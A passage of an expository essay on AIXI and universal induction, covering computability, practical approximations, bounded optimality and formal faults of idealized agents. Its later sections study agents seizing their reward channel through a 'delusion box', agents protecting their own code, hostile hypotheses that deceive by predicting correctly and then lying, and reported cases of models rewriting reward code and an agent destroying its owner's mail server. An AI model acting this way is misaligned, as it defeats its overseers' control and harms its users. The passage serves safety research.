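Critics of the universal prior complain that it depends on the choice of universal computer and that nobody can compute it. Defenders point out that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these answers conflict, because the computable approximations need not converge. The methods people can follow may therefore still depend on the choice of universal computer as data accumulate.

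In the alternating-bits example, Laplace's rule keeps giving each bit a probability of about one half, while a rival that reserves some weight for alternation comes to predict each bit with near certainty. More data will not make their predictions converge. One cannot dismiss Laplace's rule as a bad approximation of the ideal, either. Sterkenburg notes that any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of universal computer and some limit on running time.

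A forecaster who uses the universal prior itself and lets the estimates improve for as long as possible still has no procedure that avoids Putnam's argument. The forecast has to come before the event, so the forecaster must decide when to stop. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make it, the forecaster has no procedure to follow.

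Sterkenburg therefore thinks that advising people to approximate the universal prior is little more than advising them to consider as many hypotheses as possible. He applies this argument to work on neural networks. Chris Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks with random parameters tend to compute simple functions, meaning functions whose descriptions a common compression algorithm can shorten. Sterkenburg finds this interesting, but doubts that it helps to treat compressed length as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. Every predictor favours whatever has a short description in some code, so it is more useful to ask which data suit the networks' particular preference.

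His criticism is convincing as far as universality goes, but some of the mathematics survives in methods that people can use. On any sequence, a weighted average of predictors does almost as well as each of its members. If a predictor has weight w, and we score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the average falls behind that predictor by at most

$$-\log_2 w \text{ bits}$$

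in total, however long the sequence is. With 1,000 predictors of equal weight, the shortfall is never more than about 10 bits. This holds for a pool of ordinary programs just as it does for the universal prior. The guarantee covers only the predictors in the pool, but it is a reason to average them instead of picking one, and a designer could have learned it from the uncomputable case.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

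AIXI has to plan as well as learn from the universal prior, and planning can make it even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal for a perfect agent must at least be limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approach it and it would be useless as a guide to practical research. They found that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it, is not limit-computable.

One reason is that an agent may be unable to tell whether two actions are tied. If their estimated values are 0.7314 and 0.7313 and still changing, the true values may be equal, and no finite amount of calculation may settle whether they are. An agent that accepts any action within, say, 0.01 of the best does not have to find out. Leike and Hutter also show that this margin can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

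The other reason concerns environments that might end. For an agent with no fixed lifetime, Hutter's original definition counted only the rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another earns 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without further rewards. The original AIXI chooses the 0.01. Leike and Hutter changed the definition to count every reward the agent receives. They did so mainly to make the agent easier to compute, but the change also improved the ideal, because the new version maximizes expected reward and the old one did not.

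The table lists the levels of computability that Leike and Hutter proved sufficient. Level 1 means computable and level 2 means limit-computable. Each level above the first requires an oracle that solves the halting problem for the machines one level down.

| Agent | To find the best action | To come within a fixed margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with no fixed lifetime, original definition | 4 | 3 |
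| AIXI with no fixed lifetime, new definition | 3 | 2 |
| An agent that knows its environment, which never ends | 2 | 1 |

No version of AIXI reaches level 1, for a reason much like Putnam's. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's choices. Another program could then serve as an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent makes exactly those choices, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after it does anything else. AIXI would eventually learn to expect no reward from its own choices and would then choose something else, which contradicts the assumption that these were its choices.

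Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, also describe a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time. Limit-computability may be necessary for an ideal to guide anyone, as they believe, but it may not be sufficient, because an agent that has to act now, like the forecaster facing a deadline, cannot tell how good its present estimate is.

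### Two approximations of AIXI

Hutter first tried to make AIXI computable by keeping its equation and limiting the length and running time of the programs in the universal prior. In chess, the resulting agent would beat any player that searches every line of play within the time limit. But such players are very weak, so he called the agent practically useless.

AIXItl, Hutter's second attempt at a computable version of AIXI, looks less like the original. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of its own expected reward. AIXItl admits only programs for which it can find a proof, of limited length, that they never overestimate this reward. It runs all the admitted programs in every cycle and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that no admissible program within the limits on program length and computation time can give a higher estimate.

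The guarantee has two drawbacks. AIXItl ignores a program that plays superbly if its moves cannot be justified in this way. Before it acts, AIXItl also has to check every string that might be a proof, and there are about 10^3010 of these if proofs can be up to 10,000 bits long.

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009) describes an agent that runs on a workstation but lacks such guarantees. The agent averages over prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits and are a much smaller family of models than all programs. It samples several hundred or several thousand possible futures, concentrating on the promising ones, instead of computing AIXI's complete plan. The agent came close to the best possible score on eight small tasks whose rules it had to learn for itself.

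| Task | Cycles of experience | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|
| A corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Two doors, one with a tiger behind it | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses against a random player | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The ninth task was a version of the arcade game Pacman with about 10^60 possible states. The agent saw only the walls around it and a few hints about food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to hunt the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the same agent to handle real images or sound.

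AIXI clearly helped in one way. Its equation separates learning from planning, and "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaces each part with something practical to compute. The paper also tests how much the planning contributed by substituting a simpler method that looks only one action ahead before choosing at random. This made little difference on most tasks, but the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97 in a version of the tiger task where the agent has to listen while sitting down and then stand up before it can open a door. AIXI did not provide the family of models or the sampling method, and nobody measured how close the agent came to AIXI, only how it scored in the games. AIXI therefore guided the choice of parts but, unlike the carpenter's ideal, was not used to measure the result.

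### When an estimate is as hard as the answer

A computable ideal may also be hard to approximate. Some theories hold that the mind performs Bayesian calculations, and critics have objected that these would take far too long. A common defence is that the brain only approximates them. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, a letter to cognitive scientists by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, criticizes this defence, citing proofs that such calculations can be just as intractable to approximate.

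Suppose a coin flip sets each of 40 switches, and a lamp lights only if the switches satisfy a long list of conditions. Suppose also that a fast program could estimate the probability that a particular switch is on, given that the lamp is lit, with an error of up to 0.49. Even estimates this rough would be enough to find a solution. If the estimate for the first switch is at least 0.5, the true probability is above zero, so at least one solution has that switch on. If the estimate is below 0.5, the true probability is below one, so at least one solution has it off. We can set the switch accordingly and estimate the next one, given the switches already set. After 40 estimates, the lamp will be lit if any solution exists.

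The crude estimates would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, which most computer scientists believe no program can do. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved a result like this in 1993. Brains may still use sampling or other shortcuts, but these can be fast only on some of the problems that a general Bayesian model covers, so the theory has to specify which ones. Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that exact calculation becomes tractable if the network of variables is close enough to a tree and each variable has few possible values. Researchers know less about which restrictions make approximation tractable.

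MetaEthical.AI would need an enormous search even if finite estimates replaced its Kolmogorov complexities, and nobody has shown that a search requiring less computation would find nearly the same answer. So even once someone has written an exact specification, approximation may not be the only work left.

### When closer is better

Julia Staffel, a philosopher who has written a book on approximating ideal rationality, asks what an agent gains by moving closer to an ideal. Take someone who is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60 per cent confident that it will not. Her confidences are incoherent, and if she pays 60p for a £1 ticket on each outcome, she is sure to lose 20p, like a buyer of the overpriced shares in the logical induction market.

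We can also score her accuracy with a penalty. For each statement, we square the difference between her confidence and the truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), then add the results.

| Confidence in rain, in no rain | Certain loss | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | 20p | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 55%, 55% | 10p | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 50%, 50% | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
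| 10%, 90% | none | 1.62 | 0.02 |

Moving from 60 towards 50 per cent on both statements reduces the loss and makes her more accurate whether or not it rains. De Bona and Staffel proved in 2018 that there is a general way of approaching coherence that brings both benefits. But the credences in the last row are perfectly coherent, and if it rains they are much less accurate than the ones she started with, so becoming more coherent is sure to improve her accuracy only if she moves in the right direction.

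The right direction is easy to find for two opposite statements, but in general finding it may be as hard as solving the lamp puzzle, because complete confidence in every condition of the puzzle is coherent only if a solution exists. No program can check the coherence of beliefs about arithmetic in every case. Logical induction avoids this difficulty by approaching coherence over time, without identifying the coherent beliefs in advance.

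Economists study a similar problem in the theory of the second best, named after a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. If the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, satisfying more of the others can make things worse. For example, a monopoly that pollutes a river produces less than a competitive industry would. If nobody can tax the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may increase output and pollute the river more.

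The same can happen inside a single agent. Suppose an agent overstates all benefits and all costs by 20 per cent. Offered a benefit of 10 at a cost of 11, it compares 12 with 13.2 and rightly declines. It never chooses wrongly, because the two errors cancel. If someone then corrects only its estimates of costs, it compares 12 with 11 and wrongly accepts. A partial correction can cause the same mistake, because the agent accepts the offer whenever it overstates costs by less than about 9 per cent.

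This is compatible with De Bona and Staffel's result. If both errors shrink together, the agent moves in a straight line from 12 and 13.2 towards 10 and 11, and declines the offer at every point. The problem arises when the errors are corrected one at a time, which is how people usually improve complicated systems.

AIXI explores without any special instruction, because over a long life the information it gains increases its total reward. The Pacman agent built by Veness and colleagues had only enough computing power to plan a few cycles ahead, and exploring often seems not to be worthwhile over such a short period. They therefore made the agent take random actions during training, which AIXI's equation never recommends for their own sake. This departure from AIXI improved the agent's performance because an earlier departure, the short planning horizon, had weakened its incentive to explore.

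### The best program for the machine

A different response is to choose a standard that a limited agent can meet. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, thinks it is a mistake to view the mind as approximating Bayesian rationality in any reasonable sense of "approximating". He then considers falling back on the view that the brain is rational given its limited resources.

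Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave this idea an exact form for AI in 1995, and called it bounded optimality. In shorthand, the bounded-optimal program is

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in P_M} V(p, M, E, U),$$

where M is a particular machine, P_M is the set of programs that run on it, E describes the environments it will face, and V is the expected value of the utility function U when the machine runs p. The standard applies to the program as a whole, and does not require each of its decisions to be ideal.

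Their example was a machine that sorts mail. Suppose a parcel arrives every two seconds. One program reads 90 per cent of addresses correctly in one second, and another reads 99 per cent correctly in five. The second program comes closer to perfect reading, but the parcel has gone before it finishes, so the first is better for this machine. With a processor five times faster, the second would be better.

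Designers will rarely find the best program, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as the best program does on the original machine. Programs can sometimes meet this standard even when the deadline is unknown. A designer can run a method with a limit of one second, then two, four, eight and so on, and keep the latest answer. If the deadline comes just before the eight-second run ends, almost 15 seconds have passed, but the latest answer comes from the four-second run. A machine four times faster makes up for the difference.

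Bounded optimality avoids Neth's dilemma, since the best program for a machine is by definition one that the machine can run. But the best program is still an ideal that designers usually have to approximate, because finding it would require them to know which environments the machine will operate in and to search an enormous set of programs.

### From beliefs to values

Russell and Subramanian's definition takes the utility function U as given. Bounded optimality can therefore replace AIXI as a standard for how a limited agent should think, but a separate account of what the agent should achieve is still needed. A specification such as Ku's or Christiano's could serve as U. The definition would still pick out a best program, even though no computer could calculate that program's score.

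However, the designers would be in a much worse position than Veness and colleagues, who could judge their Pacman agent by counting the pellets it ate, without knowing how close it came to AIXI. The designers would have no such score for an estimate of what Ana the smoker would value on reflection.

An ideal of value is less demanding than an ideal of prediction in one respect. Putnam proved that no program can learn every computable pattern, but a practical version of Ku's program would only have to be right about the people who exist. A modest program might achieve that even if it failed on other possible brains. The calculation might also be easy for human brains even though it is intractable in general. Neither the diagonal argument nor the complexity results rule out these possibilities, but someone would have to find out which features of brains make the calculation easy and check that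 the shortcut depends only on those features.

The theory of the second best applies here in full, because reducing one error while another remains can make the AI's choices worse. Suppose that Ku's full program would give Ana's craving a strength of 10 and her considered wish to be rid of it a strength of 12, so that not smoking ranks first. A crude version detects only half of each, compares 5 with 6, and still gets the ranking right. Then a better scanner measures the craving in full, perhaps because cravings are easier to find in a brain than the standards by which a person judges them. The total error falls from 11 to 6, but the AI now compares 10 with 6, ranks smoking first, and starts buying her cigarettes.

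## What the study of AIXI revealed about idealized agents

AIXI gives designers only limited help in building programs, but an exact definition may also be useful because people can prove what is wrong with it. AIXI is the best test of that claim, since researchers have had 25 years to look for its faults. Some faults concern what the agent pursues, and others what it believes about the world and itself.

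### Control of the reward channel

AIXI receives its reward as a number along with its observations. According to the topic page *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control this number instead of doing what its users wanted to reward. Ring and Orseau modeled this concern in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* in 2011.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) places an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the agent and the world. In each cycle the agent produces an ordinary action and a program for the box, which the box applies to what the world sends back. If the agent programs the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum, it receives that reward regardless of its ordinary actions.

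The agent first has to learn that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r the average reward it expects if there is a box and it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), because without a box the agent could at best earn 1. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With an average reward of 0.5, the agent switches to the box once it is 67 per cent sure that the box exists. With an average reward of 0.9, it switches at 91 per cent, so higher rewards delay the switch but do not prevent it.

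Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others that differ from it mainly in what they maximize.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved, preferably soon | Sends itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Sends itself a predictable sequence |
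| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Avoids using it for long |

The goal-seeking agent can switch to the box especially early. If ten cycles of work would achieve the goal, but three cycles of false observations would appear to achieve it, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(3−10), which is less than one per cent. The knowledge-seeking agent resists because a sequence it wrote itself teaches it little about the world beyond the box. But it seeks information regardless of what people want, so it is hardly a solution for designers with another purpose.

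An agent that controls its own reward may still need to protect its code. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the only program that can replace the agent's is a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to zero. The best reward-maximizing agent then behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged. It fixes its reward at 1 and uses its other actions to protect itself. Ring and Orseau called these results "statements" backed by "arguments", and gave proofs only where they could.

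The obvious repair is to define the goal in terms of the world instead of the agent's inputs. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should consider many possible utility functions and treat its experience as evidence about which one is right. Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent should infer a model of the world from its observations and calculate utility from that model. Suppose a cleaning robot has taped a photograph of a clean floor over its camera. If its utility depends on what the camera shows, it gets maximum utility. Under Hibbard's proposal, the robot would use its memory of taping up the photograph to infer that the floor is still dirty, so it would get zero utility.

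*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* presents this as the natural way to stop an agent from manipulating its own reward, but notes that the agent needs an accurate model. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. Some universal agents have no such model. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIQI, which directly predicts its total reward over a fixed number of cycles, rounded down to one of M levels. With ten levels, a total of 0.47 counts as 0.4. Hibbard's repair would not fit AIQI without major changes, because AIQI has no model from which to calculate whether the floor is clean.

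Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* defines general utility functions over histories of actions and percepts, so a false percept can still raise the score. Designers could subtract points for actions that tamper with the sensors, but they would have to identify those actions in advance.

### Goals that lose their meaning

A goal about the world can lose its meaning when the agent replaces its model of the world, as with Soares's diamond-making AI. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan. The original AIXI does not have this problem, because its reward is a number whatever the world consists of. Designers who repair the first fault therefore have to deal with this one.

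Suppose a heating system's goal is to keep a room warm, and its model contains only two states, warm and cold. It then learns to model the air and the walls separately. Warm air with warm walls clearly counts as warm, but the original goal doesn't specify whether warm air with cold walls does.

One could answer by comparing predictions. Suppose the thermometer reads high 90 per cent of the time in the old "warm" state, 10 per cent in the old "cold" state and 70 per cent in the new mixed state. A blend of three parts warm to one part cold also gives 70 per cent, so the mixed state would get three quarters of the value of warmth. This is the kind of definite procedure de Blanc argued such agents need. But it preserves only the old state's predictions, not the reason anyone wanted that state, so three quarters is far too high if the owner cares about damp on the walls.

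de Blanc suggested some approaches and tried them on examples, but there still appears to be no accepted procedure.

### Utility without a limit

Once designers can choose any utility function, they may choose one with no upper limit, such as the number of happy people. AIXI would then have to add up enormous utilities multiplied by tiny probabilities, and the sum may not exist.

Suppose a series of hypotheses predicts 10, 100, 10^4, 10^8, 10^16 and 10^32 happy people, each number the square of the one before. If each hypothesis takes ten more bits to write down than the last, its weight falls by a factor of about a thousand. With the first weight set to 1, multiplying each number by its weight gives roughly 10, 0.1, 0.01, 0.1, 10,000 and 10^17. These products shrink at first, then grow without limit as the series continues. A few extra bits can describe a far larger number, and the largest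 number that a program of a given length can produce grows faster than any computable function of that length.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, under an algorithmic probability prior, a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities only if it is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to the choice between policies. If utility is computable and unbounded and depends only on what the agent perceives, expected utility cannot rank any policy above another.

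He listed four ways out: let utility depend on more than perceptions, consider fewer environments, use an uncomputable utility function, or bound utility. An uncomputable utility function can be better behaved than a computable one. For example, if the utility of a sequence of perceptions is its Kolmogorov complexity, utility has no upper limit, but every policy still has finite expected utility because a short program cannot print a sequence of high complexity.

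de Blanc thought a bound was probably the simplest repair, and most later work on AIXI assumes one, usually with rewards between 0 and 1. The price is that large numbers eventually stop mattering much. If no outcome can be worth more than 1 and a billion happy people are already worth 0.99, any number of further people can add at most 0.01.

Even a bounded utility function may leave the agent with no best plan. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action in cycle t. Acting in cycle 10 gives 0.9 and acting in cycle 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more cycle is always better, but waiting forever gives 0. They exclude such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, which here means that very late events can change it only slightly. They proved that their version of AIXI has an optimal policy for every continuous utility function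 of this kind.

### An agent outside its own world

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, calls AIXI "dualistic" because AIXI is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. None of AIXI's hypotheses includes AIXI itself, because the hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not.

If AIXI controlled a robot from a computer in a cabinet, it might destroy that computer without expecting to lose anything. Even if the robot had smashed other cabinets with a hammer and seen the results, AIXI would never have experienced the end of its own rewards. It could form the hypothesis that smashing its own cabinet would end them, but hypotheses on which the rewards continue would fit its experience equally well. AIXI also plans as though it will choose the best action in every later cycle, even after the hammer has destroyed its computer.

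In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to prove that such failures occur. They studied the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. The original agent takes its actions as given and predicts only percepts, whereas joint AIXI applies one universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so that the same laws can explain both. Researchers had usually assumed that this repair would fail, but nobody seemed to have analysed it in detail.

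The test used a very simple environment that returns whatever the agent has just done, a 1 for a 1 and a 0 for a 0. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain of this, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct responses tends to zero. Similarly, a forecaster who gave each correct response a probability of 99 per cent would give a run of 1,000 a probability of about 0.00004. The probability that the original AIXI assigns to the whole run never falls below some fixed positive level.

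Some probability goes missing because some programs stop printing, and the proposed repair scales up what remains so that it adds to one. If the prior gives 0.45 to the correct response and 0.05 to the wrong one, half is missing, and the repair changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. With this change, joint AIXI eventually predicts any environment without randomness correctly, whatever actions it takes. It is not known whether this extends to environments with randomness, or whether the unrepaired agent would ever choose the actions on which it fails. The proof therefore supports the usual criticism less than critics might have expected.

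How AIXI values its own survival also depends on whether one reads the missing probability as death or as ignorance. In an example from *Value Under Ignorance*, action 1 always earns 1, while action 2 either earns 2 or, with probability one half, ends the interaction before any reward arrives. The first cycle's reward counts for 1/2, the next for 1/4 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If an ending means death, always taking action 2 is worth

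$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23,$$

and the agent prefers action 1. Suppose instead that it is ignorant of what follows and assumes the worst possible reward, which in this example is 1 per cycle. The value V of always taking action 2 then satisfies V = ½(1 + ½V) + ½, which makes it 4/3, so action 2 is better.

The two readings agree if the worst possible reward is 0. If rewards are negative, death becomes attractive because it stops them. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter found in 2016 that such agents can be suicidal. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. An agent that treated the missing probability as a chance of death might ignore the hammer and avoid situations in which many of its hypotheses happen to stop printing.

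### Agents that cannot model their equals

AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, so they leave out AIXI and other agents like it, which are uncomputable. Two AIXIs playing a game would each wrongly model the other as computable.

Game theorists had met a similar difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who learn about one another in a repeated game will approach an equilibrium if each gives some probability, however small, to the truth about the other. They called this condition a grain of truth. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why it is hard to meet. Suppose each player has a list of strategies the other might follow and works out the best reply to the whole list. One player's best reply may not be on the other player's list. Adding it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore their best reply,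 which may then be missing from the first player's list.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano avoided this circularity in 2015 with a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program prints 1 greater than p?", where the program can itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers prevent the contradiction that makes the halting problem unsolvable. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will print 1 with a probability above one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

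A version of AIXI with such an oracle can consider environments that contain other agents with the same oracle. The oracle is uncomputable, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a program can approach the answers of one such oracle through successive estimates. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this to programs that print symbols from any finite set, not only 0 and 1. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because it is easier to approximate than the original AIXI is known to be. The one serious limitation they see is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat the possibility of improving itself.

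Meulemans and colleagues go further and make the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Its hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent. Two copies of a 1,000-bit agent take hardly more bits to describe than one, while two unrelated agents of that size take about 2,000. The prior therefore gives more weight to universes in which agents resemble one another, so the agent's own choice becomes evidence about what others will do.

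This can change the outcome of a game. Suppose two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If q is the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), so cooperation is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Classical game theory recommends defection even against an exact copy, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Philosophers still argue about which view is right, so adopting this repair means taking a side in that dispute as well as fixing a technical problem.

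Meulemans and colleagues also proved that an oracle exists that can answer questions about a universal predictor with access to that same oracle. Their proof limits how many times a program may consult the oracle before printing each bit. Agents that use this oracle can therefore plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, whereas reflective oracles allow planning without a limit.

### Do as told or suffer forever

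Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a poor choice of universal computer, or reference machine, can do lasting harm to AIXI, although it does only limited damage to predictions.

Suppose an agent can press a green button or a red one. Green earns 0.05 per cycle on average and red would earn 0.9, but the agent has not tried red. We can choose a reference machine that has a very short program for the hypothesis that everything happens as an ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent presses green, but that its reward will be zero forever if it ever presses red. Leike and Hutter give this hypothesis a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.01, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, so the agent is about 99 per cent sure that the hypothesis is true.

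Pressing green is worth 0.05 under both hypotheses. Pressing red is worth nothing if the threat is real and at most 1 if it is not, so it is worth at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1=\frac{0.01}{1.01}\approx 0.0099.$$

The agent therefore presses green. It then sees exactly what both hypotheses predicted, so their relative weights stay the same. Only pressing red could show that the threat is empty, so after a million cycles of pressing green, the agent is still 99 per cent sure that the threat is real.

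The same construction works for any computable way of behaving, as long as obeying is worth more than ε. If the green button earned only 0.005, the agent would have so little to lose that it might try red. The construction can therefore keep AIXI's performance near zero forever, but not at zero. In a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, it can keep AIXI following a policy that gets a third of the bits right, although guessing would get half. It doesn't work on an agent that cares only about its next reward, because a threat about the future cannot affect that agent.

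Shane Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* still uses AIXI as the upper limit of this measure. But Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has the top score only if it and the test define the prior with the same universal Turing machine. If the test uses a different machine, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum.

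AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved this in 2002, but Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy and any rival to it, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

Contrived machines are hard to forbid because a natural machine is hard to define. One could require the chosen machine and a trusted one to imitate each other with short programs, but the bad machine in this example can meet that requirement. It needs only seven extra bits to imitate the good one, and the good one can imitate it with a short program if the policy is simple, as "always press green" is. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine to trust. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by letting machines simulate one another at random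 and looking for a stable distribution, but no such distribution exists.

More exploration would help. Tor Lattimore's 2013 agent BayesExp sometimes acts just to learn, and its average performance approaches the best possible for any choice of machine. But it has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard of performance by walking into a trap, because once it is stuck, even the best policy achieves little. Leike and Hutter left open what a good standard would be. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), constructs a prior that stops AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, from taking any action at all.

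### Hostile hypotheses

Christiano argued in 2016 that even if nobody chooses a bad reference machine, the universal prior on a natural one might contain hypotheses that work against the user. Some short programs simulate universes with simple physics, in which intelligent beings may evolve. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make decisions, and that whatever they write in a prominent place in their universe counts as a prediction. They might predict correctly for years so that their program gains weight, then give a false prediction when it matters. According to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, one decision they might want to influence is which program people write and run next.

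Such a program competes with one that simulates our universe and reads the data from the right camera. The comparison below uses invented program lengths.

| Part of the program | Honest | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 400 bits | 300 bits |
| Where to read the output | 300 bits | 50 bits |
| Choosing this camera among all the targets | none | 200 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 550 bits |

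The hostile program would have 2^150 times the weight of the honest one. If the beings had to divide their efforts among so many targets that specifying one took 400 bits, the honest program would outweigh the hostile one by a factor of 2^50. Nobody knows the real figures. The beings have one advantage, which *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* calls an anthropic update. They can concentrate on data that someone actually feeds into a universal predictor, whereas the honest program must single out the camera without that information.

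A natural reply is that a good method of reasoning should take simulations as seriously as they deserve. If the universal prior assigns some probability to interference, so should we, and then this is no attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes how a defender of this reply partly gave it up, after seeing that hostile beings can use the fact that an agent is computing the prior's predictions, while the prior gives no extra weight to this possibility. A commenter on that post thought the problem lay more in decision theory than in belief, since nobody would have a reason to attempt such interference against an agent known to ignore it. Others doubt there is a problem, and *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether the argument makes sense at all.

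Penalizing slow programs is not an obvious fix, because the honest program also has to simulate billions of years before it reaches the camera. There is a theorem about the dogmatic prior but none about the hostile one, and the dispute over the hostile prior is about numbers that no one can calculate.

The argument matters for specifications of values because these specifications use the same tools. *Some problems with making induction benign* describes a scenario in which people use a universal predictor to find out what someone in a sealed room will say after a year of thought. Christiano's 2012 definition similarly identifies Mei as the shortest program that fits her recordings. If that program turned out to be a universe whose inhabitants imitate her, those inhabitants would choose the number that the AI maximizes.

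### Old worries and new results

| Fault | What was familiar | What formal work added |
|---|---|---|
| Control of reward | Yudkowsky's argument about AIXI | Which kinds of agent do it, and a threshold |
| Changes of world model | Philosophical disputes about what old terms refer to in new theories | A statement of the problem for agents |
| Unbounded utility | The St Petersburg paradox, from the eighteenth century | A proof for a whole class of utility functions |
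| No model of itself | A plain consequence of AIXI's definition | One failure, a partial repair and open questions |
| No model of equals | The grain-of-truth problem in game theory | Reflective oracles |
| Bad reference machines | A suspicion that the choice might matter | A proof that it can matter without limit |
| Hostile hypotheses | Little | An argument, but no proof |

The clearest discoveries concern expected utility and reference machines. Running programs would probably not have revealed them, since both depend on the full universal prior, which no program can use. The work on reward control depends less on the mathematics. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that turns in circles because its designers rewarded it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and one can predict that behavior without AIXI.

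Reward control is also the fault with the best evidence from trained systems. Anthropic reported in 2024 that language models trained on a series of exploitable tasks occasionally rewrote the code that calculated their reward. The evidence on self-destruction is much weaker. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect someone's secret and did not realize that its owner would no longer be able to use it. This resembles the robot with the hammer, but the cause is different, because nothing in the agent's design prevented it from representing its own mail server, whereas AIXI cannot represent the machine that runs it. The remaining faults depend on universal priors or perfect planning, so experience with trained systems provides little evidence about them.

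AIXI's equation fits on one line, yet specialists studied it for 15 years before two of them proved that its optimality depends on the choice of reference machine. MetaEthical.AI and QACI are far longer, and only a handful of people have examined them closely. The lack of comparable proofs against them is therefore only weak evidence that they are sound.

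## Testing value extraction on simulated agents whose values are known

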